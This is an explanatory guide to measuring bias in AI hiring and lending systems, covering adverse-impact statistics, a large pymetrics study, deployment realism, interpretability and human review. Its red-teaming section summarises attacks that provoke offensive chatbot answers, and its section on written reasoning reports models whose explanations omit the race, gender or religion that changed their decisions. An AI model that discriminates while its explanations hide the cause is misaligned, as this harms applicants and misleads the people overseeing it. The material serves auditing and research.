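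## Measuring outcomes in real decisions

Pymetrics screens job applicants using models that score how they play online games. These models don't take names as input, so a name-swap test can't show whether they are biased. An evaluator needs to analyse outcomes for real applicants instead.

### Choosing the applicants, the decision and the job

The main calculation is just division. Most mistakes happen earlier, when the evaluator decides whom and what to count.

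The *applicant pool* should contain everyone who sought the job and could have been selected, but records often leave people out. If a screening company keeps only the applications that received a score, someone who gave up on a timed game because of a disability won't appear, and the pass rate for disabled applicants will look higher than it is. Records may also count a person who applies five times as five people.

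The decision being measured could be the software's recommendation, the interview invitation or the job offer, and it is best to analyse each one. Under the US Uniform Guidelines, employers generally don't have to analyse each step separately if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, but under *Connecticut v. Teal* applicants can still sue over a single step.

The unit of analysis should normally be one job at one employer, even when a company screens for many employers and would have much more data if it analysed all their jobs together.

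### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for job 1, and the screen passes 50 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the rule in August 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines, and it still appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Job 1's ratio is below 0.80, and 40 Black applicants would have had to pass for it to reach that threshold.

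The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb that helps the agencies focus on serious differences, not as a legal definition. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not if it depends on a handful of people.

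The ratio can also be misleading when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. If a screen passes 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is high, at 0.92, even though Black applicants fail five times as often. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is only 0.75, even though the difference is one hire per 200 applicants. Evaluators should therefore report the selection rates alongside the ratio.

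According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says its plan to rescind the Guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. Selection rates would still be useful in court if every agency dropped the 0.80 line. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, for instance in a claim that an employer had a "pattern or practice" of it.

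### Checking for chance

Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so McNemar's test doesn't apply here. The usual choice is the *two-proportion z-test*:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups combined. In job 1, 85 of 200 people passed, so *p̂* is 0.425 and

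$$z = \frac{0.50-0.35}{\sqrt{0.425 \times 0.575 \times 0.02}} \approx 2.15$$

Evaluators usually call a result statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.05. The result for Job 1 is significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.03. If two more Black applicants had passed, it would not have been, because *z* would have been 1.85.

The test checks only whether the two rates differ, although people often take a ratio of 0.70 with a significant *p*-value to mean that the true ratio is below 0.80. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio in job 1 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the data are good evidence of some disparity but only moderate evidence that it is larger than the four-fifths rule allows.

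The ratio can change a lot with one hire when samples are small. In an example from the EEOC document, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The *z* value is only 0.5, and the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence.

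But a small sample can also hide a serious disparity. If 30 white and 30 Black people apply for a job and 15 of the white applicants pass, the difference is statistically significant only if seven or fewer Black applicants pass, a ratio of pass rates of 0.47 or less. An exact test, which is safer with numbers this small, is stricter still. An employer who reports "no statistically significant disparity" for a job like this has therefore given very little evidence that there is no serious disparity.

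### Why pooling jobs can mislead

Suppose the same screen also handles job 2, where Black applicants do slightly better:

| | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio, white | Impact ratio, Black | Size of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

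When the evaluator pools the jobs, the ratio rises to 0.90 and the difference is no longer significant, but the same Black applicants have still failed the screen for job 1.

Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist in any single job. In the earlier example of engineering and support jobs, the pooled impact ratio for women is 0.59, although it is 1 for each kind of job.

Separating jobs leaves fewer applicants in each comparison, but the *Mantel-Haenszel test* can compare groups within each job and then combine the evidence. Suppose ten jobs each have 20 white and 20 Black applicants, and 10 of the white applicants and 7 of the Black applicants pass in each. In any one job, *z* is about 1 and the difference could easily be chance. Across all ten, the combined *z* is about 3. The test works well when the disparities mostly go in the same direction, but opposite disparities still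 cancel out, so evaluators should also publish the results for individual jobs.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest study of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used pymetrics' own records to analyse about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants.

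Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths line, as pymetrics had found earlier. But the gap is too large to be explained by chance. With roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from white applicants, *z* is about 40.

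Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They flagged a position for adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and *z* was at least 1.96. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction:

| Group | Positions analysed | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to positions flagged after correction |
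|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The corrected figures better indicate how common the problem is. The uncorrected result still matters to an employer with a single flagged position, because a regulator investigating that employer would not normally adjust for hundreds of tests at other companies. If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

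Even a breakdown by occupation would hide some of the detail. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 17% of the positions were flagged after correction. A breakdown by sex alone would have missed more. Fewer than 2% of positions showed adverse impact against women, but 44% of applications from Black women went to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women specifically.

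Reports of such results can easily confuse applications with applicants. About 26% of *applications* from Black people went to flagged positions, and about 31% of Black *applicants* applied to at least one. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI), gives 26% as the share of applicants. It also describes the AI system as having "discriminated" against them, which is a stronger claim than adverse impact.

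Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, and a study it funded found that the seven models inspected had been designed to avoid adverse impact. The later disparities may have arisen because real applicants differed from the people in pymetrics' test data. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

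### Two ratios for the same applicants

The study also reports an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, although the pooled selection rates give 0.90. This is almost certainly because the study's tables average the ratios from individual positions, which fits their description as a "microaverage across positions". The reported ratio of 0.962 for white applicants supports this explanation, because they had the highest pooled selection rate and their pooled ratio would be exactly 1. Averaging the ratios for jobs 1 and 2 gives 0.85 for Black applicants and 0.95 for white applicants, compared with pooled ratios of 0.90 and 1.

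An average of this kind tends to fall below 1 even without bias, because the comparison group for each position is the one with the highest selection rate, and chance probably raised that rate a little. If four groups of 30 applicants each had a true pass rate of 50%, the average ratio would be about 0.85. The effect shrinks as positions receive more applications, and those in the study received 2,404 on average. Still, 0.839 partly reflects the choice of comparison group and shouldn't be read as a pooled result close to the four-fifths line.

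Testing for significance against the most successful group also produces more false alarms than the *z* formula implies, because the formula assumes that the evaluator chose the two groups in advance. Some of the 82 positions are probably false alarms for this reason, but it is unlikely that most are. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a fixed comparison group beforehand or by using a test designed for several groups.

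### People whom every employer rejects

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow the same person across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. If applicants had been turned away from each position independently at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were turned away from all ten.

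Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor result could count against someone at several companies. Some companies also used the same model. When researchers had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 of its models, every person passed at least 52. But people who applied at random to jobs similar to those they had chosen would have needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

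The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large US firms, where repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance. But the experimenters designed those CVs to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weak applicants would get more rejections even if no two employers shared any software. The pymetrics data therefore show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers using the same vendor.

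### Missing race data

Pymetrics had no race on record for about 60% of its applicants, either because they had declined to answer or because the employer had not let pymetrics ask. Unlike individual refusals, an employer's decision to block the question removes its positions from the analysis entirely. The headline figure of 10.6% therefore covers only 772 positions, and the figure for the other 974 is unknown.

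When applicants decline to state their race, the selection rates calculated for a position can be wrong. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and half of each group passes. Among white applicants, 25 of the 50 who passed and 25 of the 50 who failed state their race. Among Black applicants, 15 of the 50 who passed and 25 of the 50 who failed do. The recorded selection rate is then 50% (25 of 50) for white applicants and 37.5% (15 of 40) for Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75, although the true ratio is 1.

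Bommasani and colleagues expect their study to underestimate the total amount of adverse impact, because it leaves out many affected applicants and positions. That seems likely for the number of people affected, but including the missing data could raise or lower the percentages. Pymetrics asked about race on an exit screen after the games, presumably before people knew their results, so a distortion as large as the one in the example is unlikely.

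A simple check is to compare the pass rates of people who did and didn't state their race, because a large gap could mean that the people who answered were unusual. In the pymetrics data, the four groups in the table passed about 55% of the time, compared with an average of 58% for all applications. This gap is small and may reflect different weighting.

Race data may become scarcer in the United States. The EEOC separately plans to rescind the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, according to the law firm Seyfarth. If it does, some employers will probably stop collecting data they no longer have to keep.

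### Guessing race from names and addresses

Analysts sometimes infer race when nobody has recorded it. This is common in US lending, because lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgages. A widely used method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with the racial breakdown of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for the racial mix of the neighbourhood. Someone with the surname Washington in a mostly Black neighbourhood would get a high probability of being Black. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work with and did not try to infer missing races.

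Random errors in the labels make a disparity look smaller. Let *a* be the share of people labelled Black who are actually white, and *b* the share of people labelled white who are actually Black. If the mislabelled people pass at the same rate as others of their true race,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

In job 1, the true rates were 50% and 35%. If 20% of the people under each label are in the wrong group, the measured rates are 47% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold.

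Errors in inferring race are often not random. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and are selected at a rate of 35%. The other 40 live elsewhere and are selected at a rate of 50%, the same as white applicants. The true selection rate for Black applicants is 41%, and its ratio to the white rate is 0.82. An analyst who infers race from neighbourhood would count the 40 as white and get rates of 35% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. The ratio would then be 0.70, which would be flagged even though the true ratio would not.

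Collecting more applications fixes neither problem, and it makes the wrong answer look more precise. The best check is to infer race for some applicants who have stated it, then compare the measured gap with the true one. If the two differ, no conclusion should rest only on a ratio of 0.78 or 0.82 from inferred data.

### From a recommendation to a hire

Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable, because with thousands of applicants per position, few recruiters would have had time to look through those the software had not recommended. But the researchers had no records of interviews or hires, and clients used the scores in different ways. Some clients, for example, saw applicants in five tiers instead of two.

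Recruiters' decisions can change the impact ratio. Suppose the employer in job 1 interviews 80% of the applicants whom the screen recommends and 20% of the rest. It would interview 50 white applicants (40 recommended and 10 not) and 41 Black applicants (28 and 13). The impact ratio is 0.70 for recommendations but 0.82 for interviews. Recruiters could also widen the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which human decisions informed by an algorithm were more discriminatory than human decisions alone.

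An evaluator with only the software's outputs should therefore report a disparity in recommendations, not in hiring.

### What the gap leaves unexplained

Suppose job 1 requires a forklift licence, which 50 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black applicants have. If the screen passes exactly those people, the licence requirement explains the whole gap. Now suppose 50 applicants in each group have the licence, and the screen passes all of them except 15 Black applicants. The selection rates are the same in both cases. Only data on qualifications can distinguish the two, and Bommasani and colleagues had no such data.

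They also could not tell whether people with high scores did the job better, which is relevant to the employer's business necessity defence, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. They present their results as grounds for an investigation.

Outcome records don't show which input caused a disparity either. A gap in a game-based screen might come from a test of reaction speed, a test of risk-taking or several games together. The pymetrics models always give the same score for the same inputs, so an evaluator who can run them could test the effect of reaction speed by rescoring job 1's applicants with everyone's reaction speed set to the average. If the screen then passed 48 white and 44 Black applicants, reaction speed would account for most of the original gap.

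That would give the employer a good reason to check whether fast reactions matter in the job. But removing the game might not solve the problem, because a model retrained without it might rely more on another game that measures much the same thing.

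## Judging whether a result holds in deployment

Employers rarely use a hiring model exactly as a name-swap test does. To judge whether the result still applies, an evaluator can start by listing the differences between the system under test and the system in use. For a fictional employer, the list might look like this:

| | In the test | In use | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer yes or no | Pick the top 10% | Use the employer's own instructions |
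| Context | Job title | Full advert and company description | Add both to the prompt |
| Length of conversation | One request | Long chat with a recruiter | Put a typical chat before the request |
| Settings | Randomness off | Vendor's default | Run each CV several times on the default |
| Model version | March release | September release | Rerun the test on the September release |
| Users | Invented CVs in standard English | Real CVs, some with typos | Use recorded applications |
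| Human reviewer | None | Recruiter chooses from the shortlist | Run a trial with recruiters |

The next step is to test the differences that could plausibly change the result. Evaluators can start by running the same CVs through two set-ups, the original and a full copy of the deployed one, because seven rows with two options each give 128 combinations, too many for most evaluators to test. If the gap between groups is about the same in both set-ups, the original result probably holds in deployment. If the gap differs, they can switch one row at a time to find the cause.

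Suppose the gap is 1 percentage point in the original set-up and 3 points in the deployed one, each with a standard error of 1 point. Only the second gap is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the set-ups differ. If the two runs used different CVs, the 2-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same CVs in both runs usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because the evaluator can compare the set-ups one CV at a time.

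### Four demonstrations on small models

Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments in 2024 in which a result from one test did not hold under other conditions. In the first, CV summaries got similar ROUGE scores across groups but led a simulated manager to interview white candidates more often. To find measures that could have predicted this gap, the team also compared the summaries' length and tone and counted words suggesting reliability or emotional intelligence. Models with larger interview gaps also showed larger differences between groups on these measures.

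One pair of summaries shows how the original score could mislead. A CV under the name John Harris got a 1,009-character summary and an interview. The same CV under the name Diego Hernandez got a 733-character summary and no interview, although that summary had the better ROUGE score (0.42 against 0.33). The new measures look promising, but with only five models, their agreement with the interview gaps could be partly luck.

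The second experiment concerned *red teaming*, in which evaluators try to provoke a system into bad behaviour. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, and four chatbots answered the questions with "women" as the target group. Llama 3 8B looked the most prone to offensive answers across all the attacks combined, but the least prone when Mistral 7B wrote the questions. A company that used only Mistral 7B to write its questions would therefore have judged Llama 3 8B the fairest of the four chatbots.

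In the third experiment, the team placed up to five ordinary questions and answers about school maths or health before a hostile question about gay people. The smaller of two Gemma 2 models seemed more offensive than the larger one without this earlier conversation, but less offensive with it. The size of the effect also varied with the topic and the model that wrote the attacks, so testing one kind of conversation would not show how a chatbot behaves in others.

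The fourth used Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, to draw white, Black, Asian and Latina women. Users can adjust its *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At a setting of 3, a classifier gave all four groups similar scores for sexual content. From 7 upwards, it scored the images of Latina women far higher than the rest. The classifier itself may be biased, but a developer who tested only the lowest setting would not have seen a disparity to investigate.

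These experiments used small models of the time and simple simulations, so they are poor evidence of how often results fail to carry over to deployment. They do show that each kind of failure can happen, and most of the checks take little effort.

Real users also write differently from the people who design tests. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, as a finished product. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in less privileged English dialects, and typos widened the gap, so a test with perfect spelling would have understated it.

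Realistic text needs the same controls as invented text. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of tweets in African American English, which crowdworkers had paired with "translations" into standard English. The workers had also corrected punctuation and removed emoticons, and in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing could therefore look biased against the dialect.

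### Searching for a test the system passes

When a test can reasonably be run in many ways, someone can keep trying until the system passes. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this *discrimination hacking*, by analogy with "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It doesn't have to be deliberate. A developer who rewrites a prompt after every failed test, and stops at the first pass, may sincerely believe that the last rewrite solved the problem.

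Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four standard types of prediction model to keep approval rates similar for men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly choosing which records to train on and which to keep for testing:

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
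| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was the worst by a factor of about two, but a company that reported only the chosen split could present it as the best.

Reporting only the smallest gap from several tests can greatly understate a system's true gap, even if every test is competently run and honestly described. If the true gap is 5 points and each test has a standard error of 3 points, the smallest gap in ten independent tests will be about 0.4 points on average.

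Changing the evaluation alone can have a similar effect. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found that one model's fairness score varied widely depending on how they evaluated it. *Fairness hacking* (2024) covers cases where someone maliciously chooses an evaluation to hide unfairness.

The remedies resemble those for p-hacking. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They also point out that US courts expect claimants to show that a disparity is more than random variation, and argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a comparable standard. A developer can set aside some CVs while adjusting the system and test on them once at the end. An auditor can ask how many versions of the test came before the published one.

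Setting aside test data does not help if the people in deployment differ from the people in that data. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression in one area of Boston, the gap was 8.7 points. In another area it was 30.6 points. A lender moving into a new city, or an employer hiring for a new occupation, needs new data from that city or occupation.

### Adding an employer's details

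Earlier research had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate racial and gender gaps in name-swap tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They used real CVs from IT workers and four different anti-bias instructions. With the simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

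Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. With Meta's company description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps favoured women. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer could not dismiss the gaps as harmless because of their direction.

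The differences also interacted. When the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the gap produced by Meta's description disappeared, but it came back when Karvonen and Marks added the 10% rule. For that last step they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older 3.5 version, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly every candidate. This is a good reason to test the complete deployed set-up first, since testing written reasoning and the 10% rule separately could miss their combined effect.

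It is unclear why the extra details had this effect. Removing the diversity language on Meta's careers page left gaps of similar size, so that language probably wasn't the main cause. The new instructions may have put more candidates near the borderline, where a small preference can change the answer. Realistic prompts may also be harder for models to recognise as tests.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) paired CVs from Karvonen and Marks's dataset with job descriptions and tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Every model showed at least one gap of roughly 3 to 5 points in favour of women or candidates with Black-coded names. Adding job descriptions addressed a limitation of the earlier study, which mostly lacked them, but the new study did not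 repeat the earlier study's comparison of simple and realistic prompts.

Neither study included the leading models of late 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gap in shortlisting by newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5, but that doesn't show how those models would respond to a particular company's description and cutoff. An employer can find out by running a name-swap test with its own prompt.

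### What written reasoning leaves out

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search the explanations from models with significant gaps, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the explanations for 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

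Arcuschin and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications with the same finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one because of the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

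In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, however, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned gender when explaining its decisions. The team counted statements that gender was "not a factor" as mentions, so a mention doesn't by itself show that gender affected the decision. Explicit reliance on race or sex in the reasoning is worth investigating, but its absence is very weak evidence of fairness. Comparing decisions on matched CVs is a much better check.

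### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then change the numbers and see whether the output changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for *open-weight* models, those anyone can download.

Karvonen and Marks compared average activations for texts about Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction *u*, scaled to length 1. They then changed each activation *v* to

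$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 and the other 7, the midpoint is 5, and the edit puts every application at 5 whatever the name. In four open-weight models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every set-up and usually below 1. The cost was a drop of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

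A name-swap test can show that changing the name changed the decision, and the internal edit adds evidence about how. For example, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The outputs alone can't show whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. But editing the race direction, which came from a separate set of texts, also reduced this gap, so the models were probably treating the college partly as a sign of race. The same method might help show whether a model that marks down an address is using it as a stand-in for ethnicity.

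The evidence still isn't conclusive, because a direction derived from names can also encode other things the model associates with those names, such as social class. A useful control would be to edit an unrelated direction by a similar amount and check that the gap remains. An edit that works on Gemma also doesn't show what causes a gap in a commercial model whose internals the evaluator can't access.

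Internal tests can also find a racial signal in a model whose decisions look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications identical except for racially distinctive names. Approval rates showed no racial gap, but inside the model the difference between the two sets of names grew from layer to layer. Amplifying that difference at certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions. The effect was much stronger in one racial direction than the other, and this asymmetry was reversed in Qwen 2.5.

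Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that tests of outputs are not enough. That seems right if the aim is to find hidden weaknesses, but their experiment does not show that the model discriminates in ordinary use. Their amplifications added between five and forty times the average difference between the names, and no ordinary application would contain a signal that strong. The experiment does show that the model can use race in its decisions, which gives a lender good reason to try more prompts and settings before relying on the clean result.

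Steering experiments can also reveal influences that a model's explanations omit. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that strengthening a model's internal signal for "Black" changed its predictions about whether patients would become violent, but the model's written reasoning did not reveal the cause.

But the right signal is hard to find. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace theirs to specific features of the model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that models spread information about race across many internal units, in ways that differ between models. An internal check developed for one model may therefore need to be rebuilt for another.

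### Human reviewers

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Whether human review protects applicants depends on what the reviewers do.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the qualified candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so participants had to favour one group. For well-paid jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI advice. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. When the AI's bias was milder, favouring white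 candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them in 75% of their choices.

Participants who rated the advice as poor still shifted towards it in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of those was statistically significant on its own. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not solve the problem.

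The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters defer to AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, and they had only four minutes. They were also online volunteers, not professional recruiters. But recruiters often work quickly too, and a biased recommendation can do the most damage when candidates are similar.

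A study of real recruiters found that they partly corrected the software. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters can look at an AI-generated list of candidates before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list. The researchers compared the share of available women whom each process selected with the share of available men:

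| Process | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, without review | 0.699 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest results. The comparison between the last two rows is weak evidence for that, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The ratios also use all available CVs as the baseline, so a batch of vacancies in male-dominated fields would score lower even if recruiters treated everyone equally. There is better evidence that recruiters corrected the list. On the vacancies where they used it, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791.

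The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one group copied the AI and the other corrected it. For instance, Jobindex hid names and photos in its search results, while the experiment showed names and memberships of ethnic societies. An employer can run its own trial by hiding the AI's recommendations for a random half of vacancies. If the gap in interview rates between groups of applicants is larger when recruiters see the recommendations, the software is making their decisions less equal.

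### When a model or its applicants change

A bias result applies to the version of the model that was tested. In the paired tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-coded names, GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, favoured Black-coded names by 0.61 points, and the later GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither men nor women. An employer upgrading from each model to the next would have needed a new test each time. Size matters as well as age, because Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap of the fourteen models and the bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later, had none.

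Further training can change a model's preferences substantially. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's demographic group stated explicitly. Models that had gone through *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

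To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew about two and a half times. This is strong evidence that post-training changed how the models treated these groups. But post-training also made the models respond three to five times as strongly to qualifications, so part of the increase probably arose because they had barely distinguished between candidates before. Employers therefore have reason to test a model after the vendor's last round of training, and to include disability in the test, since a model that favours women and Black applicants may still penalise disabled ones.

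Results can drift even if nobody changes the model. Jobindex never retrained its recommendation system during the 27 months that Kaya and Bogers studied, but the ratio for its top picks rose by about 0.002 a month, or nearly 0.06 over the whole period. They suggest this happened because the mix of people in the CV database changed.

An evaluator should therefore record the model version, settings and test date with every result, and rerun a fixed set of CVs after each change. The set needs to be fairly large, because detecting a gap of 2 points can take about 2,000 pairs.

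## Testing compliance with other legal rules

Discrimination law compares how a system treats different people, but many other rules on AI compare nobody. For instance, a law might forbid software from producing certain images, or make its developer keep records. How much a test of outputs can settle depends on what the rule asks for:

| The rule asks for | Example | What a test of outputs can do |
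|---|---|---|
| No outputs of a certain kind | No sexual images of real people without their consent | Show a failure with a single output, but never rule failures out |
| A level of performance | A transcription tool that gets at most 5% of words wrong | Settle most of the question, if the test resembles real use |
| A process | A written risk assessment before release | Almost nothing |
| Good intentions or reasonable conduct | No deliberate political slant | Give a reason to investigate |

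If an AI system generates a prohibited image, a safeguard failed in that case, but the developer may still have carried out its risk assessment, because even careful companies miss things. A chatbot could also give 10,000 harmless answers even if nobody had assessed its risks. Evidence of whether a developer followed a process has to come from records and from the people who were supposed to follow it.

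Many rules mix these types. EU law now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has also applied to systems that were on the market before August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An evaluator can generate 1,000 images and count how many carry a mark. But the marking must also be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". If cropping removes the mark from 300 of the images, the evaluator still needs to find out whether any available method would have produced a mark that survived cropping.

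### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 3,000 requests and gets no prohibited outputs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, and with none in 3,000, about 1 in 1,000. On a service that handles a million similar requests a day, 1 in 1,000 would be 1,000 failures a day. If the developer had seen one failure in the 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 630.

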